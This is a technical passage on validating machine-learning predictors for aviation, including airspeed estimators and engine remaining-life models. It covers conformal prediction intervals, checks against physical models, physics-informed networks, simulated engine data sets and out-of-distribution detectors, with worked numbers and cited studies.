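In the simplest form of this method, engineers set aside calibration flights that they did not use in training. They take one randomly chosen window from each flight, run the model on it and record the size of the error. For a 99% interval, they sort the n errors from smallest to largest and take the one in position (n + 1) × 0.99, rounded up. With 999 flights, that is the 990th error. If it is 8 knots, the interval is the model's estimate plus or minus 8 knots.

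This works because, if a new flight is like the calibration flights, its error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 1,000 errors. It therefore has a 99% chance of being among the 990 smallest. The model can be a network of any size, and even a bad model gets a valid interval, though a wide one. The real coverage depends on which 999 flights are used for calibration, but is usually between 98.3% and 99.5%.

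The symmetry depends on exchangeability, meaning that the errors would be just as probable in any other order. This assumption is slightly weaker than independence, but successive readings from one flight still violate it because errors tend to carry over from one reading to the next. Calibrating on one window from each flight largely avoids this problem. The guarantee then applies to one random window from a new flight and does not limit how misses are arranged within that flight.

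At ten estimates a second, a 99% interval misses 360 of the 36,000 readings in an hour. If the misses were scattered, a display could smooth them out. If they came together, the crew would see 36 seconds of airspeeds outside the stated range. The estimator could be right throughout 99 flights and wrong throughout the hundredth, and its intervals would still have 99% coverage. The hundredth flight might well be the one with ice on the probes, because the guarantee is an average over all conditions and doesn't limit the miss rate in icing.

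Engineers can make the guarantee cover a whole flight by recording the largest error from each calibration flight. If the 990th smallest of these errors is 14 knots, there is a 99% chance that the estimate will stay within 14 knots of the truth throughout a new flight. The interval is wider, but the guarantee is far more relevant to safety. However, to reduce the chance of an error outside the interval from one flight in 100 to one in 100,000, the method needs at least 99,999 calibration flights.

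Another version for time series adjusts the interval as it goes along. Adaptive conformal prediction changes the miss rate it aims for, αₜ, after every reading:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here α is the long-run miss rate that engineers want, errₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. With α = 0.01 and γ = 0.005, each miss lowers αₜ by 0.00495, which widens the next interval, and each success raises it by 0.00005. These changes cancel out when one reading in 100 is a miss, so the long-run miss rate approaches 1% even if the readings are not exchangeable.

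But the method needs quick feedback on whether each interval was right. The airspeed estimator can check its intervals against the probes while they work, but not when they freeze, which is when the crew needs the interval. The adjustments also change part of the learned component in service. The network's weights stay fixed, but a regulator that excludes learning in operation would have to decide whether a self-adjusting interval counts as learning.

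An engine's true remaining useful life may become known only months after it is predicted, or never. Francken (2022), in *Uncertainty modelling in remaining useful life estimations of aircraft engines*, used a random forest, which combines the answers of many decision trees, to produce a probability distribution for each engine's remaining life. The distributions became narrower, and the estimates more accurate, as the engines neared failure. Narrow distributions are trustworthy only if they are also calibrated, meaning that about 90% of their 90% intervals contain the true remaining life. Checking this takes many engines that have run to failure, because successive estimates for one engine tend to be right or wrong together. The thesis plots its distributions for 11 simulated engines, and even 11 independent cases would determine that percentage only to within about 41 percentage points.

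## Checking predictions against physical models

Test scores and prediction intervals depend on recorded outcomes, which are scarcest in the conditions that matter most. Engineers can also compare the network's output with that of a physical equation or simulator, which gives an answer even for conditions that no recorded flight includes.

Comparing predictions with a physical model is more useful for some networks than for others. Some networks are faster approximations of an algorithm that engineers already trust, so every output can be checked against that algorithm. For other quantities, such as airspeed, physics rules out some values but doesn't determine the correct one. Sometimes no adequate physical model exists, which is often why a network was proposed.

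### Copies of a trusted algorithm

Collins's cruise-level network seems to be a copy of this kind, so engineers can run it beside the original algorithm and look for the largest difference between their outputs. If part of the ODD has no data, they can generate some by running the algorithm, which takes some computing time. They should check most closely where the algorithm's output jumps. If it outputs 35,000 feet above a certain weight and 37,000 feet below it, a network that smooths out the jump might output 36,000 feet, which the algorithm would never do.

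*On the Generalization Properties of Deep Learning for Aircraft Fuel Flow Estimation* (2024) describes a network that imitates BADA, a set of aircraft performance equations from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL. BADA supplied the fuel flow for 101,000 flights by 101 aircraft types. The researchers trained the network on 64 types and tested it on the other 37, according to how much each differed from the training types.

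A test like this measures how well the network copies BADA, and a perfect copy would reproduce any error in BADA's estimates of the fuel that aircraft burn. Jarry, Dalmau and colleagues (2025), in *A Neural ODE Approach to Aircraft Flight Dynamics Modelling*, compared BADA-based simulations with recordings from Airbus A320s. The simulations underestimated fuel consumption by 150 kg on average, partly because BADA describes new aircraft and engines burn more fuel as they age.

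### What physics can establish about airspeed

In steady level flight, lift equals weight, and the standard equation for lift gives the speed:

V = √(2W / (ρ S C_L))

W is the aircraft's weight, ρ the density of the air and S the wing area. C_L is the lift coefficient, which depends mainly on the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. A 60-tonne aircraft with a 122 m² wing and a C_L of 0.5 flies at about 216 m/s (420 knots) at an altitude of 10 km. Its airspeed indicator, calibrated for the denser air at sea level, would show about 255 knots.

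To use this as a check on the airspeed estimator, engineers would look up C_L by angle of attack in a table from flight tests. If the table is 5% out, the computed speed changes by about 5 m/s, or more than 6 knots on the indicator, which is over half of the estimator's 10-knot error limit. An error of 2 tonnes in the weight can add as much as 3.6 m/s. In a turn with 30 degrees of bank, the wing has to lift 15% more than the aircraft's weight, and a check that ignored this would give a speed 7% too low. To avoid constant false alarms, the check might have to accept any estimate within 10 m/s of its own figure, or about 12 knots on the indicator, so it would pass some estimates that break the 10-knot limit.

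Ice causes a worse problem because it changes the shape of the wing, which then produces less lift at the same angle of attack. If the loss is 10%, the table still gives a C_L of 0.5 when the real value is 0.45, so the check gives 216 m/s when the aircraft is flying at 228 m/s. The estimator may make a similar error because it learned how pitch, thrust and speed are related from flights with clean wings. Both would then give similar wrong speeds during the kind of flight the estimator is for. The vanes that measure angle of attack are also exposed to the same icy air as the probes.

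A check based on different physics would be more useful. GPS gives the aircraft's speed over the ground, and the flight computer can subtract the last wind it measured before the probes froze. With a ground speed of 248 m/s and a tailwind of 20 m/s, the result is 228 m/s, and ice on the wing doesn't affect it. The estimate becomes less reliable as the aircraft flies into different winds. Engineers call this approach analytical redundancy because it replaces an extra sensor with a computation from other measurements. *Airspeed estimation for UAVs using only propeller feedback* describes a drone system that computes airspeed from the propeller's power and rotation rate, without a model of how the vehicle flies. Ice on the drone's wing would not directly affect that calculation, but ice on the propeller would.

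Engineers can also check how fast the airspeed estimate changes. If thrust exceeds drag by 30,000 newtons, a 60-tonne aircraft in level flight speeds up by 0.5 m/s every second, so an estimate that rises by 10 m/s in one second is suspect. It could still be right, because a gust can change airspeed almost instantly. A rate check also won't catch an estimate that drifts slowly away from the true value.

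### When there is no adequate physical model

*A Supervised Machine-Learning Approach For Turboshaft Engine Dynamic Modeling* (Paniccia, Tucci and colleagues, 2025) explains why the helicopter manufacturer Leonardo tried neural networks for predicting engine torque. Detailed engine simulations are too slow to run in real time. Simpler models need expensive test flights for tuning, and engine wear can make that tuning obsolete. The team trained its networks on five inputs normally available in flight: the pilot's collective lever (which raises or lowers the rotor's lift), air temperature and pressure at the engine intake, rotor speed and airspeed. The data came from 196 test flights, with more than 35 hours of recordings. The team kept 16 flights for the final test, including some with rapid sweeps of the controls.

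Engineers validate such a model by comparing its output with measured torque on flights it was not trained on. They can add common-sense tests, such as whether torque rises when the pilot raises the collective and nothing else changes. Paniccia and colleagues also used a method that searches for a short equation linking fuel flow to torque. An engineer can read such an equation and object to it, which is an advantage over a network. But the equation comes from the same recordings as the network, so agreement between the two would not be independent evidence.

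A physical model may also compute in only one direction. *A Machine Learning Framework for Turbofan Health Estimation via Inverse Problem Formulation* (Leyli-Abadi, Thil and colleagues, 2026) uses an engine simulator that computes seven sensor readings from ten numbers describing the condition of the engine's components. A maintenance team needs to infer the components' condition from the readings, but different states of wear can produce nearly identical readings. An estimate could therefore reproduce all seven readings and still attribute the wear to the wrong component.

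### Building physics into the network

Developers can also use physics during training. A physics-informed neural network is one that they penalise for breaking a known equation as well as for missing the recorded answers. *VERaiPHY* (2026) gives the quantity that training reduces as

L(θ) = L_data(θ) + λ L_phys(θ)

where L_data measures the errors on recorded examples, L_phys measures how badly the outputs violate the equation, and λ sets the weight of the second against the first. This is most useful when data are sparse and the physics is well understood, because developers can calculate L_phys for inputs that have no recorded answer.

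The penalty produces a compromise between the recorded data and the equation. Suppose a recorded airspeed is 222 m/s, the lift equation gives 216, and both terms are squared errors. If the penalty's multiplier, λ, is 1, the total error is lowest at 219, which matches neither value. A larger λ moves the output towards the equation even if the recording was right. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Hard Nonlinear Equality and Inequality Constraints* (2025) describes this as trading accuracy against physical fidelity, with no guarantee that the output satisfies the equation. Training can also stall when the two terms pull the network's weights in opposite directions.

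The penalty acts only during training. The aircraft carries only the trained weights, which do not check new outputs against the equation. A low average penalty can also hide large violations. If one training window in 10,000 breaks the equation by 50 m/s and the rest obey it exactly, the average squared violation is the same as if every window were off by 0.5 m/s. *Learning with Embedded Linear Equality Constraints via Variational Bayesian Inference* (2026) states that penalties do not ensure that a constraint holds everywhere, in training or in use. *Hard-Constrained Neural Networks with Physics-Embedded Architecture for Residual Dynamics Learning* (2025) adds that small errors can build up over a long prediction until the result is physically implausible.

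Physics-informed networks could in principle extrapolate beyond their training data, because the physical equation built into them still holds there. *Improving physics-informed neural network extrapolation via transfer learning and adaptive activation functions* (Papastathopoulos-Katsaros, 2025) reports that they often extrapolate poorly. *VERaiPHY* advises developers always to validate such extrapolation.

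A hard constraint is stricter because the network's structure makes every output obey it. One method, projection, moves each output to the nearest value that satisfies the equation, and *Guaranteeing Conservation of Integrals with Projection in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2025) applies it to totals that must stay constant. A simpler method is to calculate one output from the others. Vertical speed equals airspeed times the sine of the climb angle, so if a network outputs an airspeed of 200 m/s and a climb angle of 3 degrees, the vertical speed must be 10.5 m/s. If the real airspeed is 180 m/s, the airspeed and vertical speed are both wrong but still consistent with each other. A hard constraint is also harmful when the equation is wrong. Forcing the estimator to obey the clean-wing lift equation would guarantee a wrong airspeed when the wing is iced.

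In a hybrid model, an equation gives a first estimate and the network learns only the residual, the difference between that estimate and the correct value. Designers can then limit the network's correction. If the equation gives 216 m/s and the software restricts the correction to 10 m/s either way, the final estimate will be between 206 and 226 m/s whatever the network's weights are. The drawback is that this range can exclude the correct value, as it did in the icing example, where the correct value was 228 m/s.

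Engineers can also check the network's outputs in flight without changing the network. The check can be ordinary software with a written requirement, such as rejecting any estimate that differs by more than 10 m/s from the value given by the lift equation, and developers can trace and test it under DO-178C. This makes it much easier to assure than a penalty applied during training, although its usefulness still depends on the equation.

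### Experiments on flight dynamics and airspeed

Jarry and colleagues built a hybrid model of the A320 called NODE-FDM. It calculates vertical speed, ground speed and Mach number from known formulas. Small networks estimate fuel flow, pitch and the rates at which airspeed and climb angle change, and the program adds up those changes in four-second steps to produce a whole flight. The data came from nine aircraft flown by the airline Aigle Azur. The training set had 5,000 flights from five aircraft, the validation set had 500 from two, and the test set had 500 from the other two, so no aircraft appeared in more than one set.

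NODE-FDM and the BADA-based simulation started from the same points and used the same recorded control settings. The table shows the average size of their errors over the test flights.

| Phase | Altitude, NODE-FDM | Altitude, BADA | Airspeed, NODE-FDM | Airspeed, BADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 93 m | 215 m | 1.7 m/s | 3.3 m/s |
| Level flight | 9 m | 12 m | 0.7 m/s | 0.9 m/s |
| Descent | 182 m | 560 m | 2.8 m/s | 7.3 m/s |

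These are good results, and the split by aircraft makes them more credible. But NODE-FDM was trained on the same airline's A320s, while BADA describes the aircraft type in general and is not designed to reproduce individual flights. The experiment also did not test the model outside its training range. Jarry and colleagues warn that nothing in the learned parts enforces the aircraft's aerodynamic or performance limits, so unusual control inputs could produce unrealistic flights. The known formulas would still be consistent with each other in such flights.

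Smith, Swift and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Flow Velocity and Vehicle Angle-of-Attack from Non-invasive Piezoelectric Structural Measurements*, estimated airspeed without a probe in the airflow. Sensors on the inside of a vehicle's skin picked up vibrations from the turbulent air outside, and a convolutional network used them to estimate speed and angle of attack. In 16 wind-tunnel runs, the average errors were under 2.27 m/s (0.21%) for speed and 0.44 degrees (8.25%) for angle of attack. The speed errors imply an airspeed of around 1,080 m/s, several times that of an airliner. The test data came from the middle of each run, and the training data came from other parts of the same runs. The result therefore shows that the method is feasible, but it is little evidence of how the network would perform on a new run, and even less of how it would perform in flight.

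Some teams fill gaps in their flight data with simulation. Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Network Enabled Synthetic Air Data System*, did this for a recurrent network that estimates angle of attack and sideslip, then checked the network against further flight data. Such checks are sound where real flights exist, but in the gaps the network can be only as good as the simulator unless someone collects flight data there.

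Earlier work on similar sensors found that simulated results were too optimistic. A simulated sensor has only the faults its programmer thought to include. In a doctoral dissertation, Brandl reported that a neural air-data sensor had higher uncertainty on flight data than on simulated data. Lerro, Battipede and colleagues describe the gap between virtual and real conditions as typical.

### Simulated engines as a source of truth

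Research on remaining useful life depends heavily on simulators, because airlines try to repair engines before they fail. The best-known data sets come from NASA's C-MAPSS, a program that simulates an airliner engine. According to *Hybrid quantum recurrent neural network for remaining useful life prediction* (2025), each simulated engine starts healthy, with small random differences in wear and manufacture. It then deteriorates from a chosen fault until it reaches a failure threshold, and the program adds noise to the sensor readings. The most widely used subset, FD001, has 100 training engines, one operating condition and one fault, in the high-pressure compressor.

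C-MAPSS gives one snapshot of the sensors per flight. Its successor, N-CMAPSS, uses recorded flight profiles and simulates each full flight, including climb, cruise and descent. It has far more data but fewer engines. *Deep Domain Adaptation for Turbofan Engine Remaining Useful Life Prediction* (2025) lists six engines for training and four for testing in the subset DS01, so the test set contains only four independent failures, even with millions of rows.

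In both data sets, the engines wear out in the way the programmers chose. Cheng and Miao (2026), in *CruiseBench*, give the law for the later, faster stage of damage in N-CMAPSS, leaving out noise, as

D(t) = exp(a tᵇ) − 1

where t is the number of flights since that stage began, a is between 0.001 and 0.003, and b is between 1.4 and 1.6. With a = 0.002 and b = 1.5, an engine halfway through a 46-flight decline has 28% of its final damage. A network that can measure the damage can therefore learn to read the remaining flights off the curve. On a real engine that wears by a different law, the same damage could mean ten flights or a thousand. *Disentangling Slow and Fast Temporal Dynamics in Degradation Inference* (2025) notes another simplification, which is that the simulator updates this damage once per flight and holds it constant in between.

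Cheng and Miao used only the cruise part of each flight to make comparisons between networks fairer. Their best network, TSMixer, had an average error of 3.46 flights over nine subsets, measured as a root mean square, which gives large errors extra weight. On DS01, the error was 2.3 flights for TSMixer and 10.3 for an LSTM. The DS01 engines last about 89 flights on average, and always predicting the same mid-range value would give an error of about 12 flights. The LSTM did only slightly better than that, so it had learned very little, but TSMixer had clearly learned something.

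These scores depend a lot on how the test is set up. Researchers often cap the target, so that an engine with more than 40 flights left, for example, counts as having 40. On the subset DS04, lowering the cap from 52 flights to 38 cut TSMixer's error from 6.9 to 4.3 for the same engines. Cheng and Miao also report each network at the point in training where it did best on the test data, which makes all the scores look somewhat better than they should. Published studies differ in their caps, inputs, subsets and sampling rates, and Cheng and Miao warn against combining the studies' results into one ranking.

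*An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* (Henry, Dogga and colleagues, 2026) reports an error of 8.44 flights on engines with several faults and 11.51 across all faults. Its model works from 13 averages per flight instead of a window of readings, and has 333 adjustable parameters and 411 rules that an engineer can inspect, so these errors don't show that it is worse than TSMixer. The model estimates the health of each component, then the damage, then the remaining life. This is easier to train in simulation because the simulator records the true health of every component, which airlines can't look up for a real compressor.

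Leyli-Abadi and colleagues, some of whom work for the engine maker Safran, call the C-MAPSS wear pattern unrealistic and point out that engines in N-CMAPSS deteriorate quickly and never receive maintenance. In their own simulated data, maintenance every 200 to 500 time steps restores 60–80% of the lost health. A network trained on engines that only ever get worse could easily misread one that has just had maintenance. In their tests, Kalman filters, the traditional method, remained strong competitors. But the filter used the same simulator that generated the data, and they did not address the gap between simulation and reality.

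Some of what a network learns from these simulated data may transfer to real engines. A worn compressor affects temperatures and pressures according to the same thermodynamics in the simulation and in a real engine, so estimates of component health have a reasonable chance of transferring after adjustment for real sensors. Predictions of the number of flights left are much less likely to transfer because they depend on the simulation's invented wear law and failure threshold. An applicant could use C-MAPSS or N-CMAPSS to choose a type of network, but would still need records from real engines to support a claim that its predictions are accurate to within a given number of flights.

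### How conventional simulation earns credit

Aircraft manufacturers already use simulations in place of some physical tests, an approach called certification by analysis. EASA's *Modelling & Simulation* (2020), a proposed memorandum on aircraft structures, sets out how an applicant can justify this. Verification shows that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation shows that those equations describe the real structure well enough for the intended use. EASA's *Overview of planned, under development, and final Certification Memoranda* still listed the memorandum as under comment review in December 2025.

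Applicants build up evidence by comparing analysis with tests at several levels, often from small specimens to the full aircraft. Analysts should produce their results before they receive the test data, so that they can't adjust the model to fit. EASA says that errors of up to 5% in how far a part bends, and up to 10% in stress and strain, are commonly acceptable, but that these limits are not fixed. With a 5% limit, if a wing tip bends by 2 metres in the test, the model should predict between 1.9 and 2.1 metres.

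The credit is greatest within the range the tests covered. A manufacturer can test the most severe loads on a wing and use analysis for the milder ones. A heavier version of the same aircraft goes partly beyond that range and may need limited extra testing. A model of bird strikes on metal panels needs new tests before anyone applies it to composite panels.

Progress on certification by analysis has been slow. Aviation Week's *DLR Sees Certification By Analysis Helping To Mature Technology Sooner* (2026) reports that DLR tried the approach on A320 flaps, with certification authorities on the team, and that the results agreed with existing tests. Markus Fischer of DLR said, "At the beginning, you have to test more to gain trust". In *Reliability of Composite Analysis*, written for EASA, Herman and Doeland say that certifying composite airframes still relies heavily on physical tests.

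Developers of learned predictors could adopt some of these practices directly, such as freezing the airspeed estimator, handing over its code, and letting someone else run it on new test flights. In the same memorandum, EASA warns applicants not to adjust a model's parameters blindly until it matches the test data, because the model may then be valid only for those data. This warning is much harder to follow, because training a network adjusts its weights in exactly this way, and those weights have no physical meaning.

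A structural model's predictions can be accepted between tested points because its equations hold there too. An ordinary network has no physical equation to support its predictions between those points. There is a stronger case for accepting a hybrid model with a limited correction, because the equation produces most of the prediction and the tests need to support only the correction.

### Whether agreement with physics shows safety

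An applicant might argue that a predictor is safe because it agrees with a physical model. This argument requires the physical model to be accurate in the conditions where people will rely on the predictor. Applicants can often get evidence of whether it is. For example, manufacturers fly test aircraft with artificial ice shapes on the wings, and could use those flights to measure the loss of lift and correct the airspeed check.

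The predictor and the physical model also have to fail independently. Suppose the airspeed estimator is badly wrong on one flight in 1,000, and the lift check misses one error in 100 when engineers insert errors in clear air. If the failures were independent, both would fail on one flight in 100,000. But if the estimator's bad flights all have ice on the wing, and the ice also makes the check miss the error, both fail on one flight in 1,000. Agreement between the two is even weaker evidence if engineers check the network against the same simulator it was trained on, because then it is evidence only that training succeeded.

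The applicant must also show that the agreement holds throughout the ODD. NODE-FDM's airspeed error averages 1.35 m/s, but it could be much larger on a few unusual descents, and controllers may need the prediction most on those flights.

Even a correct physical model may not rule out every wrong answer. Several patterns of engine wear can be consistent with thermodynamics, and a lift check with a tolerance of 12 knots allows errors larger than the requirement permits. Physical models are therefore more useful for rejecting outputs than for confirming them. If an estimate would require more thrust than the engines can produce, either the estimate or one of the inputs is wrong, and software can respond to the inconsistency without having the correct value.

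Finally, the argument holds only if an accurate output is enough to make the aircraft safe, and a correct airspeed does not help if the check rejects it. Suppose the check rejects correct estimates on one flight in 1,000, always in turbulence, where accelerations and angles of attack change quickly. Thunderstorms often combine turbulence with the ice that blocks probes, so the crew could lose a correct estimate soon after losing their last reliable reading. The safety assessment also has to count that loss as a failure condition and specify what the crew or the flight controls will use instead.

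## Behaviour on inputs unlike the training data

A physical check examines a predictor's output, but engineers can also check whether the current input window resembles the windows the network learned from. If it doesn't, scores from earlier test flights are a poor guide to the accuracy of the estimate. An out-of-distribution detector is software that looks for windows unlike the training data.

### Four situations

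An input can mislead a predictor in four ways. It may lie outside the ODD. It may lie inside the ODD but resemble nothing in the training data. It may look familiar although the correct output for it has changed. Or a sensor signal may be faulty or falsified, so that the input window no longer describes the aircraft's actual state. Three aviation events illustrate these situations, although no learned predictor was at fault in any of them: the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009, interference with satellite navigation, and the collapse of air traffic in 2020.

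Flight 447 was an Airbus A330 cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic. In its 2012 final report, the French accident investigation authority, BEA, concluded that ice crystals had probably blocked the airspeed probes. The speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60 and stayed wrong for 29 seconds. The autopilot disconnected, the pilots lost control of the flight path, and the aircraft stalled and fell into the sea, killing all 228 people on board.

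The blocked probes are an example of a faulty signal. A predictor that took measured airspeed as an input would have received a number with no relation to the aircraft's real speed. A range check with a minimum of 120 knots would have rejected the reading of 60, but it would accept a reading from a blocked probe stuck at a plausible 230.

Later in the same flight, the aircraft left any ODD that a designer would write for normal operations. Its angle of attack exceeded 40 degrees and it was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. The airspeed estimator would have no training data from such a fall and should give no estimate. But a simple rule for shutting it down could fail. If the estimator's ODD required the stall warning to have been silent for the past minute, the estimator would have been shut down for the whole 29 seconds, when a crew would want it, because the warning on flight 447 sounded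 briefly just as the autopilot disconnected. The warning also stopped when the angle of attack passed 40 degrees, so its silence did not indicate normal flight.

Deliberate interference can drown out satellite-navigation signals (jamming) or replace them with counterfeit ones (spoofing). EASA reports a marked increase in both since February 2022, and its list for the week to 25 November 2026 named 43 affected regions of airspace. According to GPS World's *123,000 flights disrupted by GNSS jamming* (2025), Sweden and five neighbouring countries counted nearly 123,000 disrupted flights in the first four months of 2025. Spoofing is the worse problem for a predictor because the receiver keeps producing plausible numbers. It would also undermine the GPS-based check on the airspeed estimate, because the two figures would disagree with no sign of which was wrong.

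A predictor can be wrong on familiar inputs if their relation to the output has changed. For example, a hypothetical model predicts how long an aircraft takes to taxi from the gate to the runway, given the hour, the weather, the runway in use and the aircraft type. For a clear Monday at 8 a.m. it predicts 18 minutes, because its training data always had a queue at that time. In April 2020, when the pandemic has grounded most of the world's airline flights, it still predicts 18 minutes, but there is no queue and the taxi takes 9 minutes.

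If the predictor also received the number of departing aircraft, the same morning would belong in a different category, because a nearly empty airport at 8 a.m. on a Monday would lie inside an ODD that allowed 0 to 60 departures an hour but would be unlike anything in the training data. Whether a change shows up in the window therefore depends on which inputs the designers chose. Ice on a wing is similarly hidden, because none of the airspeed estimator's 12 channels measures it directly.

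Statisticians express the difference by splitting the probability of a window x and its correct output y into two factors:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x)

The distribution p(x) describes how often each input window occurs, and p(y | x) describes which outputs go with it. A change in p(x) alone is a covariate shift, and a change in p(y | x) is a concept shift. A detector that receives only x cannot detect a concept shift that leaves p(x) unchanged.

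| Situation | Example | Can a detector find it from the inputs? |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the ODD | Flight 447 falling with an angle of attack above 40 degrees | Usually, if the ODD lists the relevant quantity |
| Inside the ODD, absent from the training data | The empty airport of 2020, for a predictor that receives traffic counts | Often, if the window differs in a way the detector measures |
| Familiar input, changed output | The same airport, for a predictor without traffic counts | No, only by comparing predictions with what later happened |
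| Faulty or falsified signal | Blocked probes or spoofed satellite positions | Sometimes, if the signal conflicts with other sensors |

Training data can miss mundane situations inside the ODD. In *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, He and Schumann (2023) examined a training set from a NASA project on a drone that taxies by camera. The aircraft in that set always rolled down the runway from near its start. The set covered ordinary operation well but had no case of an aircraft joining the runway halfway along.

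### How a detector scores a window

Most detectors give each window a score and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Engineers usually set the threshold from normal windows, for instance at the score that only 0.1% of them exceed. Detectors differ in how they calculate the score.

One method measures distance in feature space. Just before its final calculation, the airspeed network has reduced the window to a short list of numbers, called features. Engineers run the training windows through the network and record the average of the features, μ, and their covariance matrix, Σ, which describes how they vary together. For a new window with features h, the Mahalanobis distance d is given by

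d² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

For two features, a and b, each scaled to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.9, the formula becomes d² = (a² − 1.8ab + b²) / 0.19. A window with a = 2 and b = 2 is at a distance of 2.1, while one with a = 2 and b = −2 is at 8.9. The second combination almost never occurs in training, but range checks on the separate features would treat the two windows alike. The method's weakness is that the network keeps only what helped it estimate airspeed. If vibration was irrelevant to airspeed on the training flights, the network may have discarded it, in which case an unfamiliar vibration will not change the distance.

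Another method uses the reconstruction error of an autoencoder, a network that compresses a window to a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the original from them. If it has learned only from normal windows, it should rebuild those well and others badly. In *Early Fault Detection on CMAPSS with Unsupervised LSTM Autoencoders*, Sánchez, Reyes and colleagues (2026) applied this to simulated airliner engines. Their network compressed each window of 10 flights, with 21 sensor readings per flight, to four numbers and rebuilt it. They scored each window by the average squared difference between the original and rebuilt readings. They set the threshold at the mean score on healthy training data plus a multiple, such as 2.5, of the standard deviation.

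Engineers can also train several networks on the same task from different random starting weights and measure how far their outputs differ. For an ordinary window, five airspeed networks might give 228, 229, 230, 231 and 232 knots, a standard deviation of 1.4 knots. For a window unlike the training data, they might give 205, 218, 230, 246 and 251 knots, which has the same average but a standard deviation of 17 knots. The outputs differ more here because training constrained them only on ordinary windows. But all five networks learned from the same flights, so if the wings were clean on every flight, the networks may all give the same wrong speed when there is ice.

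These scores treat each window separately. A sequential test accumulates evidence, so that many slightly odd readings can add up to an alarm. The best-known is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. Let xₜ be the difference between the airspeed estimate and an independent check, scaled so that in normal flight it has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the fault of interest raises the average to 1, the running total is

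Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − 0.5)

In normal flight each reading lowers the CUSUM total by 0.5 on average, and the total stays near zero. After the fault it rises by about 0.5 per reading. With an alarm threshold of 10, detection takes about 20 readings, or 2 seconds at ten readings a second, and false alarms are on average at least e¹⁰ readings (37 minutes) apart. Raising the threshold to 15 adds one second to detection and raises the minimum average time between false alarms to 91 hours. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) notes that CUSUM gives the shortest worst-case average delay for a given false-alarm rate when both the normal and the faulty distributions are known and fixed.

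The figures of 37 minutes and 91 hours assume independent readings. A gust that makes the estimate differ from the check for several seconds would keep raising the total, as a fault would, so the 91 hours could fall to minutes.

### Why a network can be confident and wrong

Some networks report a confidence with each answer, but low confidence is an unreliable alarm for unfamiliar inputs because confidence can rise as inputs move away from the training data. Consider a network that classifies a probe as iced or clear by computing a score s and converting it to a confidence of 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ). Because the network consists mostly of weighted sums, s usually ends up growing in proportion to the distance as an input moves further from the training data in one direction. If s is 2 at the edge of the training data, the confidence is 88%. Five times as far out, s is 10 and the confidence is 99.995%,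 although the training data contains no examples there.

A network that estimates airspeed can also output a margin of error, but training fits that margin to the network's errors on the flights in the training data. On inputs unlike those flights, both the estimate and the margin are extrapolations.

Networks also make confident errors on inputs that resemble their training data. A window recorded with ice on the wing may match thousands of clean-wing windows, so the margin stays narrow even though the estimate is wrong. Valentin and colleagues write that, in camera-based landing, an image can lie well inside the ODD and cause no disagreement in an ensemble, yet the model may fail to pick out the runway features it needs.

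Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, measured the overlap between unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs. Their network located runways in single images taken during landing and was wrong on 20% of 2,212 test images. They added three monitors. One compared the aircraft's position and attitude with the ODD, another compared properties such as brightness with the training images, and the third checked for unusual values inside the network. Together the monitors caught 48% of the network's errors but also rejected 39% of the images it had got right. Dario and colleagues conclude that this loss of availability is too high for a safety-critical system.

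They then degraded the images. In moderate fog, the monitor that checks image properties rejected 79% of images, though the network was wrong on only 26%. Under the heaviest noise, the network was wrong on 82%. The image monitor rejected every image, but the monitor inside the network caught only 6% of the errors, probably because the noise distorted the internal values it relied on. So a monitor that relies on the network's internal values can fail on the same inputs as the network.

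Unfamiliar inputs can also be harmless, so an alarm that rejects them can discard useful estimates. In Smith and colleagues' wind-tunnel experiments, the network had never trained on a manoeuvre in which the angle of attack fell from 6 degrees to 3, but it still followed that manoeuvre well at Mach 8 and fairly well at Mach 5.

### Results on flight and engine data

On the simplest set of simulated engines, Sánchez and colleagues' autoencoder flagged 98% of the windows they counted as degraded and 3.4% of the healthy ones. Only 0.8% of all windows were degraded, so about four alarms in five were false. On engines with six operating conditions and two kinds of fault, it flagged 73% of degraded windows and 1.5% of healthy ones. These figures depend on when degradation is assumed to begin, which the simulated data do not mark. For convenience, Sánchez and colleagues counted the last 10% of each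 engine's life as degraded, so an alarm slightly earlier counts as false even if the engine was already wearing out.

Labelled fault data from airliner flights are scarce, so most experiments use drones. *TGTV* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector of the same name on ALFA, a public set of real flights by a fixed-wing drone with engine and control-surface failures. The detector combines prediction error with reconstruction error over four-second windows that start every half second. On flights held out of training, it caught 90% of faulty windows, and 97% of its decisions were correct. The published scores imply that it wrongly flagged about 1.2% of normal windows, or about 88 per hour of normal flight.

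ALFA is too small to test for much lower false-alarm rates. *UAV-SEAD* (2026), which compares drone data sets, gives ALFA's total length as about 79 minutes over 47 flights. Even if all 79 minutes were fault-free and a detector raised no false alarms, the zero-failure rule would show only that its false-alarm rate was below about 2.3 an hour.

Subtle faults are harder to detect. *HEP Statistical Inference for UAV Fault Detection* (Khushiyant, 2026) used 18 flights by a six-rotor drone, 12 of them with 5% or 10% of a propeller blade missing, and held out each flight in turn for testing. The best method compared how well a healthy model and a set of damage models explained each window of vibration data. It flagged 20% of healthy windows at a threshold that caught 80% of damaged ones, and 69% at a threshold that caught 95%. A majority vote over each flight identified all 12 damaged flights and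 raised one false alarm among the six healthy ones, but its result would be available only after landing.

Khushiyant's CUSUM test, which could raise an alarm during the flight, did so on every flight, damaged or healthy. On damaged flights, the alarm came after an average of 16 windows. Khushiyant gives this as about 21 seconds, but the windows overlap by half, so it may be nearer 11.

*Towards Simple Machine Learning Baselines for GNSS RFI Detection* (2025) reports 91% accuracy in detecting interference in recordings from military and civilian aircraft during live jamming exercises in Switzerland. Data from real aircraft under real jamming are rare in this field. But accuracy combines missed jamming with false alarms, and an airline would need to know the rate of each.

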